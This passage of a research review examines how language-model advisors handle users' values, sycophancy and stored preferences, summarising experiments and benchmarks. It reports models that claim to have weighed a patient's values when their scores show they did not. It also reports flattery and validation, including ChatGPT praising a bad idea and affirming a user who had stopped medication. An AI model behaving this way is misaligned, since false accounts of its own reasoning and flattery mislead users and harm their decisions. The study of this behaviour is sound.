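The models also had to indicate whether they had taken the patient's values into account. All four answered yes whenever a patient stated any values. Three reported every time that the values had influenced the recommendation, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 95% of the time. Yet Gemini 3 Pro gave the same scores to patients who put quality of life ahead of length of life as to patients who stated no values.

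A model's report that it considered someone's values is therefore poor evidence that it did. The models were instructed to work any stated preferences into their reasoning, and answering yes was the easiest way to appear to comply. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work that also found substantial differences between the preferences models state and those their choices reveal.

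Basu describes the changes in score as 3% to 7% of the maximum, which conflicts with the paper's own index. A change of 0.5 to 1.1 points on a scale with a four-point range is 13% to 27%. Dividing by four twice gives the lower figures.

Even the 13% to 27% range understates how much the models responded, because the averages include four statements that Basu did not expect to move the score. Without them, the average change was between 0.7 and 1.2 points. The index also measures change from the score a model gives when the patient states no values, which lowers the result for a model whose default already suits the patient. Claude 4.5 Sonnet started at 2, so its score could fall by only one point for a cautious patient, and it fell by half a point on average. For a patient willing to take higher risks, it rose by two points.

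Comparing opposite statements directly, as a value-swap test does, avoids this problem. In Basu's figures, scores for the risk-taking and the cautious patient differed by 2.5 points for Claude and Gemini 3 Pro, 3 for DeepSeek-R1 and at most 2 for GPT-5.2. Most models also distinguished clearly between patients who wanted a longer life and those who wanted a better one. But opposite statements about cost changed no model's score by more than one point. That may be reasonable, since a cheaper treatment isn't necessarily a gentler one, and a model could have switched to a cheaper drug without changing its score.

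### Six attempts to make a model more responsive

Basu then tried six changes to the prompt or procedure with GPT-5.2, using only the patient with chest discomfort.

| Change | Sensitivity index | Moved in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 50% |
| List the patient's values and explain how each affected the decision | 0.146 | 50% |
| Score each treatment on several criteria | 0.229 | 62.5% |
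| Explain what the advice would be for a patient with opposite values | 0.229 | 50% |
| Give examples of how values should change advice | 0.229 | 50% |
| Have a second prompt audit the recommendation | 0.167 | 50% |
| Report the model's own default leanings first | 0.229 | 62.5% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and they are smaller than they look. The rise from 50% to 62.5% means one more statement out of eight moved the score in the expected direction. The apparent harm from listing the patient's values is one point on one of the 12 statements. Two of the methods also had little chance of working. The audit could not improve the advice because nobody passed its comments back to the model. The model explained what it would advise for opposite values only after it had made its recommendation.

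Scoring each treatment on several criteria is still the most promising of the six, though one case can't establish that it works. It resembles multicriteria decision analysis, which best matched patients' choices to their values in human trials. It also added 5.6 seconds to each reply, an acceptable delay for advice about someone's heart.

The main experiment has similar limits. Basu tested two cases, ran each combination once and relied on the models' scores of their own recommendations. No clinician checked whether a recommendation scored 4 was more aggressive than one scored 2. The experiment also had no standard for how much the advice should have changed in response to a patient's values. A patient with chest discomfort may need the same tests whatever they value. Basu presents the work as a pilot and plans a larger version with 20 to 30 cases and a panel of clinicians.

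### Giving a model a profile of the user's values

Basu's patients each stated one preference. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, studied what happens when a model receives much more information. They took 959 Americans' answers to a questionnaire that measures how important 19 broad values, such as achievement, caring and tradition, are to a person. From these they chose 152 profiles that differed from one another as much as possible.

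They then had language models write 1,501 dilemmas, each a conflict between two values with both sides defensible. In one, someone has won a funded six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors, but older neighbours rely on this person for medicine deliveries, and a sister with newborn twins needs help at night.

To find out how common such conflicts are, the researchers had a model sort 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Only 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those (25%) contained a conflict between values. Because the sample is so small, the true share could plausibly be between 17% and 35%. The count also leaves out conflicts that emerge later in a conversation, as they probably would if a user at first mentioned only the salary.

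#### Selecting the values that matter for a question

Most of a person's 19 values have little to do with any one question. Poole and Jahanbakhsh selected the ones to use with a simple formula:

score of a value = its importance to the user × its relevance to the question

Importance is measured against the user's own average, so values below that average have negative importance. A language model rates each value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the value's score is its importance times its relevance. Suppose the woman with three job offers has an importance score of 1.5 for tradition, 1.2 for caring, 0.8 for security and −0.5 for achievement. Tradition is her most important value, but it scores 0 because it is irrelevant to her question. Caring is central and scores 1.2. Security is partly relevant and scores 0.4, while achievement is central but scores −0.5. The system would select caring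 and security.

The prompt then names the user's two highest-scoring values and tells the model to give advice consistent with them. It also names up to two relevant values that the user ranks below average, in her case achievement, and tells the model to give these less priority.

The researchers compared this prompt with several alternatives, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. For one alternative, they used pairs of replies to train a small add-on for each of the 19 values, which made the model more likely to write replies that expressed that value. When a user asked for advice, the system switched on the add-ons for the two selected values. Another method, activation steering, pushed the model's internal calculations towards the selected values without retraining it.

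GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each reply expressed each value, and the researchers used a rank correlation to compare the order of these ratings with the order of values in the user's profile. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. GPT-4o separately scored how well the reasoning supported the recommendation, from 1 to 5.

| What the model had | Rank correlation | Judged logic |
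|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| The user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| The full profile of 19 values | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Two selected values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Two selected values and steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Two selected values and added training | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographic details were almost useless. On this evidence, an assistant that guesses what matters to a woman from her age and politics would do no better than one that knows nothing about her.

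The two selected values worked better than the full profile, but selection alone may not explain why. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed the values to rank lower from the prompt, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.30 in a direct comparison, about the same as with the full profile. Information about what the user would give up seems to have helped the model, and a statement such as "family matters most" doesn't include it.

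#### What the better match cost

The judge's score for logic fell from 4.00 with the question alone to 3.41 with the two values and added training. Part of this drop may come from how the judge scores, because when 52 people rated a sample of the replies, their average fell only from 4.10 to 3.88. But these people barely agreed with one another about individual replies, so their ratings don't show how much the reasoning worsened.

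The match also depended on what the user valued. With the two-value prompt, the correlation was 0.47 for users who most valued protecting nature and 0.44 for those who most valued caring, but only 0.29 for achievement and 0.23 for power over others. Added training raised all four figures but did not close the gap. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the models tend to give cautious advice that puts other people first by default, so their advice has to change more to suit an ambitious user.

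The residency dilemma is an example of this default. The user strongly prioritised achievement and independence, but the model recommended staying home for the neighbours and family unless it was given some information about the user's values. Any such information led it to recommend the residency.

This default can be consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that models favour growth over connection, because the two experiments used different models and measured different things. Chen and colleagues counted bare choices between options taken from real posts, where a relationship may already have gone wrong. Poole and Jahanbakhsh rated the values expressed in written advice on dilemmas designed to make both sides defensible. The same model could easily tell one user to leave an unkind friend and another to stay near elderly neighbours. Each result describes how models handled a particular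 set of questions, and neither justifies calling models "selfish" or "caring" in general.

People could detect the effect of the two-value prompt, but it was small. In another check, 51 people rated how strongly replies emphasised particular values. They rated the two selected values 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale in replies written with the prompt than in replies written without a profile, and rated other values about the same. They did not rate replies from the trained version, where the difference may have been easier to see.

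### When models respond too strongly

Poole and Jahanbakhsh's test always counts a higher correlation as better, so it can't show when a model follows a user's stated values too closely. The hotel experiment by Reusens and colleagues can show this. They told the models that the user was a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the cheaper room every time, whatever else the rooms offered, and the other two models did so in more than 95% of cases. This is literally what the student asked for, but a student whose plans might change could save money by paying a little more for free cancellation.

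For a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's implied price for club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562 a night, in a hotel whose most expensive room cost HK$3,200. The figure is so large because price should hardly matter to someone who isn't paying, and dividing by a price effect close to zero gives an enormous number. But when the researchers also showed Gemini three earlier choices in which the traveller had taken the more expensive room, a higher price in itself made Gemini more likely to choose a room. The company, which wanted the traveller to be comfortable, could have ended up paying extra for a room that was no better.

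Models can thus respond too weakly to one statement and too strongly to another. In Basu's experiment, a patient's request for lower-cost care hardly changed the scores, while in the hotel experiment a request to save money outweighed every other consideration. The difference may come from the task, since the hotel prompt let models choose only between two rooms with visible prices, whereas Basu's models had to work out how cost should affect treatment. How firmly the user states a preference probably matters too, since Basu's patient asked for lower-cost alternatives only "when reasonable".

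### How far the results apply to models of late 2026

The experiments by Basu and by Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that putting a user's values into the prompt usually shifts the advice toward those values, but the size of the shift depends on the model's defaults and on which value the user holds. They also suggest that developers should give the model a structured way to use the values, such as comparing the options on several criteria or listing what the user would give up. Neither experiment involved people asking about their own decisions, so neither shows that users got better advice. The experiments also didn't test whether a model simply agrees with a user's opinions, which is a different problem from following the user's values.

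The exact figures probably don't apply to the assistants people use now. Basu ran the tests in February 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models. Poole and Jahanbakhsh published in November 2026, but their main model was already old and far smaller than the leading ones. Their results also varied between models. With the two-value prompt alone, the correlation was 0.35 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.54 for Qwen3-8B, which was higher than Llama's even after added training. A model that follows instructions well may therefore need only a good prompt, without added training.

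Two patterns held across all three models, so they are more likely to last. The two-value prompt worked better than the full profile, and the models matched socially minded users better than ambitious ones. Developers might remove the gap between these users by changing how they train their models, but greater capability alone won't necessarily remove it.

Stronger models may also overreact to users' stated values. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most capable model in the hotel experiment and gave the steadiest answers when the researchers reworded the prompt, but it also reacted most extremely to the descriptions of the student and the business traveller. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (August 2026) reports that frontier models systematically fail to distinguish cases where a user's stated preferences determine what to do from cases where they don't. An assistant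 with this weakness could tell the woman with three job offers that her love of family points to the council job, even though nothing she has said rules out the insurer.

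## Agreeing with the user instead of advising them

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering a user when the evidence or the user's interests do not support it. It can be hard to distinguish from good advice because both change with the user. If the woman with three job offers says she loves a fast pace, an assistant might recommend the consultancy because it gave her values their proper weight or because that was the job she seemed to want.

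### What a user's words should change

To advise a user rather than just agree, an AI should let the user's values change the weights it gives to attributes, and a firm limit can rule an option out. It should treat the user's factual claims only as evidence of how well the options do, and trust them as far as it would trust anyone else in a similar position to know. The answer the user hopes for should not affect the comparison.

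In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) similarly count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correcting, qualifying or resisting what the user said. Their grading scheme has a separate category for claims based on faith, values or morals, so the grader doesn't have to mark them true or false. Simpler definitions, such as the one in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), suit advice less well. That paper calls agreement sycophantic if the user's claim is false and genuine if it is true. This works for a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5, but not for one who says "family matters most to me", because there is no correct answer to check that statement against.

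Suppose a patient who prefers natural remedies is choosing between a drug and a herbal remedy. The drug cures 90 patients in 100 and causes unpleasant side effects in 30, while the herb cures 60 and causes side effects in five. If she cares a great deal about side effects, the advisor should give them a lot of weight. With these figures, the herb is the better choice if she minds side effects more than 1.2 times as much as staying ill. But her preference is not evidence of how often the herb works. If the advisor raised the herb's cure rate to 80 in 100 to please her, the herb would seem better for anyone who minded side effects more than 0.4 times as much as staying ill. The advisor would then wrongly recommend it to a patient who minded side effects half as much as staying ill.

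The advisor should also ask what she means by "natural". She may want fewer side effects, or she may value natural treatment for its own sake, and either preference can affect the weights. If she means that natural remedies work better, she has made a factual claim, and the advisor should tell her what the evidence shows.

Suppose a retired man has £60,000 in savings and needs £45,000 of it for rent over the next three years. He says he can bear risk and wants to put everything into shares. A 40% fall would leave him with £36,000, £9,000 less than he needs for rent. He may mean that falling prices don't upset him, in which case the advisor can give growth more weight. But if he means that he could afford the loss, he is wrong by his own figures. The advisor could suggest investing the £15,000 he doesn't need for rent and keeping the rest safe. He might understand this and still prefer to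 gamble with his rent, which would be his decision, but the advisor shouldn't assume so from a general remark about risk.

The hardest case is a user who has already chosen. Suppose the woman has all but accepted the consultancy job, writes that she has always valued ambition and thrives under pressure, and asks whether the job is right for her. She may be sincere, since people often choose a job because it fits their values. But she may also have chosen which values to mention to justify the job, and then the advisor can't rely on her message to learn what else matters to her. The advisor could ask what she would miss most about the other two offers. If she mentions seeing her children in the evening, family time belongs in the comparison too. If she has decided and only wants help with the contract, the advisor can mention any serious risk once and then help her.

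### When a leaning is evidence

An advisor sometimes has to consider which option a user hopes for, because that preference can reveal what the user values. If the woman keeps coming back to the council job although the insurer scores higher on everything she has listed, her list may be incomplete. Perhaps she liked the people she met at the council. The advisor should then add an attribute or adjust a weight, but should not change its estimates of salary and hours.

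The advisor should also count the user's leaning only once. If she says she likes the council job because she could walk home for lunch, the advisor should give more weight to being close to home. It shouldn't then favour the council job a second time because she leans towards it.

Some leanings have nothing to do with values. The woman might like the council job because a friend is enthusiastic about it, or because she wrongly believes it pays overtime. The advisor can correct the mistake and ask again. If she loses interest, her leaning came from the mistaken belief and shouldn't affect the weights.

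An outsider can't tell from a reply's tone whether it is sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) points out that sycophancy looks much like politeness, empathy and rapport, especially in advice, where there is often no clear right answer. A reply can report cure rates accurately or slant them, whether its tone is warm or dry.

### How training on approval produces agreement

Developers train models partly on what people like, and people often like replies that agree with them. So a model can earn high ratings for agreeing whether or not the user is right. The best-known example is an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects replies that users reported. In one, ChatGPT praised a business idea for literal "shit on a stick". In another, it told a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication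 and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, for this update, the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several it already used to score replies in training. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users' ratings can also favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

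The checks before release had the same weakness. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It had no specific test for sycophancy, although its rules for the model prohibited it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs-up signal alone contributed.

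Other evidence suggests that people's ratings favour agreement only slightly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public collections of comparisons in which people had picked the better of two replies. In one collection, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. In another, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

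When users made false claims about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, clearly favoured the more agreeable reply, while people in a project designed to collect diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A developer can therefore reduce sycophancy by changing whom it asks to rate replies and how it asks them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a theoretical analysis of training on human ratings, also traces sycophancy to the preferences people express rather than to a fault in how the reward model learns from them.

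Developers also use language models to score replies, which can introduce the problem without any human rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write scoring rules for 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each set of rules, and on rules for the opposite of each value. Models trained on the attractive values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposites. The gap is modest, and the team had picked values likely to produce it. Twenty values picked at random had mixed effects.

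Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, question how far approval explains why models agree with users. They took factual questions that four recent models could answer and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models often adopted the wrong answer when the claim came from the user, and far more often when it came from an apparently credible source. Telling a model that only a grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference.

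The results suggest that factual sycophancy is often a mistake about evidence, in which a model gives a user's unsupported claim too much weight. For example, the model may give a patient's belief in a herb as much weight as a small clinical trial. Training on approval could still have taught the models to defer to whatever they read.

### What happens when an assistant takes the user's side

Most questions people bring to an advisor have no agreed correct answer to check a reply against, so researchers have also measured how often models affirm the user personally. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) define social sycophancy as protecting a user's self-image too much. They compared replies from 11 models with people's replies to 3,027 requests for advice. The models offered emotional validation in 72% of cases, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the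 problem in 88%, compared with 60%. The models also avoided giving direct guidance far more often than people did.

Comforting someone is often right, so these gaps don't show that the extra validation was a mistake. A second test provides stronger evidence. The researchers took 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's side. On average, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of conflicts. Unusual moral standards can't explain this, because any consistent standard should usually give the two sides different verdicts. The rewritten stories may have made the other person look better than they deserved, which would explain some of these cases. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama-3-8B.

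This kind of affirmation affects what people do next. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot affirmed what some participants had done and disapproved of what the rest had done.

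People who used the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the chatbot more, rated its replies more highly and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In two further experiments with imagined conflicts, the effects on people's judgement were no weaker when the reply was neutral rather than warm, or when people believed it came from an AI rather than a person.

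The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from each. The researchers had found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. Still, user ratings make a poor safeguard, because in these experiments the people whose judgement the chatbot had distorted were also the most likely to rate it highly.

### When the assistant knows the user

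An assistant has to know something about a user to fit advice to their values, and many assistants now store a profile of each user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how this kind of background affects advice. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, about 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of conflicts in which a Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no background, with a student's whole conversation history, or with a short profile based on that history. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

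| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

GPT 5.1 did not become more sycophantic when given a profile, though it already failed to mention any wrongdoing in 41% of cases without one. The profile's contents may not have caused all of the increase in the other models. The prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to personalise its reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. Three models also became more sycophantic after reading long conversations that contained nothing about the user.

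Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these influences better. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree inappropriately with an invented user, then tested 14 models on them, varying the background information each model was given. A one-paragraph profile of that user raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Someone else's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced it. The matching profile increased agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

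When models had no profile of the user, they inappropriately agreed 34% of the time with users who sounded unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% for users who sounded open to it. The two groups sent different messages, so the comparison isn't exact. But it suggests that models respond to the answer a user hopes for, and that they are less likely to object when a user most needs to hear an objection.

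Personal information can make a model more or less compliant, depending on the model's role. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, had nine models answer the same questions with and without a description of an invented user's background and personality, and another model compared each pair of replies. On 250 requests for personal advice, the personalised reply was more emotionally validating in 66% of pairs but more accepting of the user's framing in only 27%, where 50% would mean no difference. In debates, the personalised reply was more open to the user's position in 70% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl conclude that personal details strengthen whatever role the model is playing, so an advisor questions the user more and a debating partner concedes more.

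That is encouraging for advice, but a reply that questions the user's framing isn't necessarily better. The researchers assigned personalities at random. A model that tells an anxious user that her anxiety is the real problem may have missed that her boss is a bully. Kelley and Riedl also found no consistent change in how models assigned blame in conflicts, whereas Jain and colleagues found large increases in sycophancy. The difference may come from the profiles. Jain and colleagues used profiles of real users and told the models to personalise, while Kelley and Riedl didn't tell the models how to use the profiles.

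Models can become more agreeable over a long conversation. Kelley and Riedl also simulated users whose immediate preference conflicted with their long-term goal, such as a user who wanted extreme workouts that could lead to injury. As the user kept objecting over ten rounds, the model increasingly supported the preference over the goal. Objections based on invented personal experience had a stronger effect than generic ones.

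In an experiment reported in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 266 people considered controversial topics, and most did so by debating a chatbot. The participants' opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's position shifted towards theirs, most often after they told a personal story.

A personal story can be a good reason to change advice. If a runner says her last training plan left her in pain for a month, she has given the advisor evidence about her body and perhaps about what she values. If she only repeats that she wants to train harder, she has given it no new evidence. An advisor that changes its advice in both cases is responding to pressure as well as to information.

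### What the remedies cost

Making a model defer less to users may also make it ignore information it should use. Shapira and colleagues found this pattern both when they compared models and when they changed the instructions given to the same model. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when a credible source suggested the answer, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of these suggestions were correct. When the researchers told models not to be sycophantic, the models also followed reliable sources less often, and the declines in deference to users and to sources were closely correlated (0.87 for the leading models).

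Training can have the same side effect. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure and how often it corrected a wrong one after seeing evidence. They trained four small models to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or both. The table shows the changes in percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B. Ideally, the model gives way to pressure less often and accepts evidence more often.

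| Type of question | Resist pressure: giving way | Resist pressure: accepting evidence | Both: giving way | Both: accepting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Little-known people and things | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training a model only to resist pressure did serious damage on two of the four sets of questions. Training it also to change its mind when it should avoided most of that damage, though the model then gave way more often in mathematics. The results were worse for some of the other models, and Qwen3, which rarely gave way before training, usually gained nothing. The tradeoff is common, but a developer can reduce it by rewarding both behaviors.

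Earlier work found similar results. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of users' valid corrections. Training the models' reasoning made them resist sycophancy while still accepting 65% to 80%. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the tradeoff between resisting sycophancy and accepting valid corrections also depends on how much a model may write before it answers. When a model has room to reason, even a challenge that offers no argument can lead it to check its work.

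Remedies for social sycophancy tend to be blunt. In the ELEPHANT study, Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to be less validating, or less accepting of the user's framing, "when it is appropriate to do so". With the framing instruction, GPT-4o accepted the user's framing 58 percentage points less often than people did on general requests for advice. People accepted it 60% of the time, so the model was challenging almost everyone. The validation instruction made GPT-4o validate users even more than before.

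Rewriting a user's message in the third person reduced excess validation more effectively. Among users whom the Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, the gap between GPT-4o's validation rate and people's fell from 76 points to 32, although the model accepted these users' framing slightly more often. Asking for two opposite perspectives made the model accept users' framing less often, but it gives a user who wants advice two conflicting answers.

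The most selective method trained Llama-3-8B to validate users only where people had done so. On general advice, the model's validation rate fell from 59 points above people's to 12 points below. Similar training against accepting the user's framing hardly worked. This weak result matters for advice about values because a user's framing often determines which options the advisor considers.

A developer could also withhold the user's profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest doing so when a task calls for factual correction, and it would also stop an assistant from applying a remembered preference in the wrong situation. But withholding the profile would remove the user's values as well as the information that prompts the assistant to agree. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiment, a model's advice matched the user's values far less closely when it was given only the question.

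None of the tests of anti-sycophancy prompts and training checked whether a model still gave different advice to people with different values. They measured how models responded to facts or how much their replies affirmed the user. A model that has learned to discount what users say about chemistry may also discount what they say about their families, but nobody has measured how much. Penalising agreement directly seems especially risky, because an advisor should agree with a user who says she would rather have time than money.

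A more promising approach is to keep facts and values apart. For the patient who prefers natural remedies, an assistant could first estimate each treatment's cure rate and side effects from her diagnosis and medical history, without seeing which treatment she favours. It could then read what matters to her and weigh the treatments accordingly. If she supplied a relevant fact at that point, such as a bad reaction to the drug, it would have to redo its estimates. No published trial has tested this procedure on advice about values, but it would make one kind of sycophancy easy to spot. If the assistant raised its estimate of the herb's cure rate between the two steps without new evidence from her, it would have changed a fact to suit her.

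## Applying a preference where it does not belong

An assistant can get the facts right and resist flattery but still give bad advice, because it applies a value the user sincerely holds to a decision they never meant it for. Suppose the woman with three job offers takes the council job because family time matters most to her, and the assistant remembers this. A month later she asks for a good book on Roman history, and it recommends one on Roman family life. But she was talking about jobs when she said family matters most. This is a form of overfitting to stated values. Researchers who study it use "preference" to mean anything a user has said they like, want or care about.

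### Four ways a preference can be out of place

An AI advisor may apply a preference that is irrelevant to the request. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes this as a known fault in the system that personalises Google's Gemini assistant. A user who likes coffee shops might ask for help planning a trip to Australia and get an itinerary built around coffee shops.

Circumstances can also keep a relevant preference from applying. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee but is at a market counter with just enough credit for coffee from the self-service urn. The user still prefers hand-poured coffee, but an advisor can't use that preference to decide what the user should order.

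Sometimes a preference belongs to a different person, or to a different role of the same user. In Venkatachary's example, a receipt for heavy metal tickets leads Gemini to suggest more metal concerts to someone who bought the tickets for a brother's birthday. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchPreS* that someone who enjoys jokes and emojis in a chat doesn't want them in a letter asking a court clerk for more time.

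Finally, the preference may have changed since the user stated it. Gemini might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. The woman with three offers may care less about short hours once her children have grown up.

### How assistants remember what users say

OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. In 2024 the assistant kept a list of notes, which it wrote mainly when a user told it to remember something. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process that compiles memories from past chats. The June 2026 version also revises memories as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a note about a past trip. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can also draw on files and connected email, and looks for personal context when it is likely to improve a reply. Gemini similarly searches a user's email, photos and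 other data, then condenses what it finds to fit into the prompt.

An assistant with memory has to record a preference, keep it up to date, retrieve it at the right time and decide whether to apply it. When an assistant mistakes one person's preference for another's, the error often starts with recording, especially if the system infers the preference from behaviour. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a parent who takes hundreds of photos at a golf course, not because they like golf but because they love the son who plays it. An assistant can also make this mistake when applying a preference, such as when it correctly records what a user likes but then recommends it as a present for somebody else.

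Applying an outdated preference is a failure to update. Many tests can't distinguish this from a failure to retrieve the newer information, because both produce a wrong answer. *HorizonBench* (2026) separates them by tying each change of preference to an event in the user's life and including the old preference among the possible answers.

Irrelevant preferences reach the assistant through retrieval, which usually compares the wording of the request with that of each memory. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of a user who asks for audio to fall asleep to. The system retrieves the user's liking for music with a strong rhythm, and the assistant recommends fast tracks. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that memory systems retrieve memories even when none are relevant, and that models then give them too much attention.

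Better retrieval can't filter out a preference that doesn't apply in the current circumstances, because the preference is still relevant to the topic. Lu and colleagues ran a relevance filter on 1,227 pairs of situations in which a preference should guide the answer in one situation but not the other. The filter judged the preference relevant to both in 98.6% of pairs. An advisor can prevent this error only at the last step, when it decides whether to apply the preference.

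### How often models misapply preferences

#### RPEval

Feng and colleagues published a test called RPEval in January 2026. Each of its 953 items pairs an everyday request with one preference, and the model has to choose whether the preference should be ignored, support a more general answer or dominate the answer. GPT-4.1 generated the material, and people checked the labels.

When the right answer was to ignore the preference, people were correct 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 was correct 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small Qwen2.5-7B 6%, although the models were instructed to judge whether the preference applied. The three larger models did far better when the preference should have dominated, at 82% to 96%. With several preferences to judge at once, people got all of them right 73% of the time, and no model exceeded 6%. In their written answers, the models rarely neglected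 a relevant preference.

Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. Their figures don't clearly support this, since the smallest of the four models had the lowest score on single preferences.

#### BenchPreS

BenchPreS (March 2026) tests whether models adapt a user's preferences to the person they are writing to. Yoon and colleagues invented ten users, whose memories average 152 items each. Five of these are writing preferences: a persona, a format, a tone, a habit such as using emojis, and a nickname. Ten models wrote messages for each user in 39 formal situations, such as sorting out a tax discrepancy, which gives 1,950 combinations of user, situation and preference. The researchers kept only cases where three annotators agreed on whether the preference was suitable.

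The *misapplication rate* is the share of unsuitable preferences that a model applied, and the *appropriate application rate* is the share of suitable ones that it applied. In one failure, a model wrote to a tenant screening company in the voice of a comedian and compared the user's rental history to a salad bar at a doughnut convention. The table shows both rates for four leading models, with the usual prompt and with a prompt to leave out unsuitable preferences.

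| Model | Misapplied, usual prompt | Appropriately applied, usual prompt | Misapplied, selective prompt | Appropriately applied, selective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 89% | 13% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 88% | 41% | 85% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53% | 88% | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 87% | 22% | 87% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models apply all preferences more or less often instead of selecting the suitable ones. A model that didn't select at all would apply suitable and unsuitable preferences at the same rate, and Gemini 3 Pro came close to this with the usual prompt. The small Mistral 7B misapplied only 38% of unsuitable preferences, but it also applied only 50% of suitable ones. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised both rates in the two model families where the researchers tried it. All ten models could list every stored preference when asked,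 so forgetting doesn't explain the results.

The volume control comparison fits some of these models better than others. The four in the table applied suitable preferences almost equally often, but GPT-5.2 misapplied fewer than half as many unsuitable ones as Gemini 3 Pro. The selective prompt cut Gemini's misapplication by 74 points and its appropriate use by only 4, so it did not simply make Gemini use all preferences less. These models could evidently distinguish suitable preferences from unsuitable ones, but often did so only when prompted.

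#### PairPref

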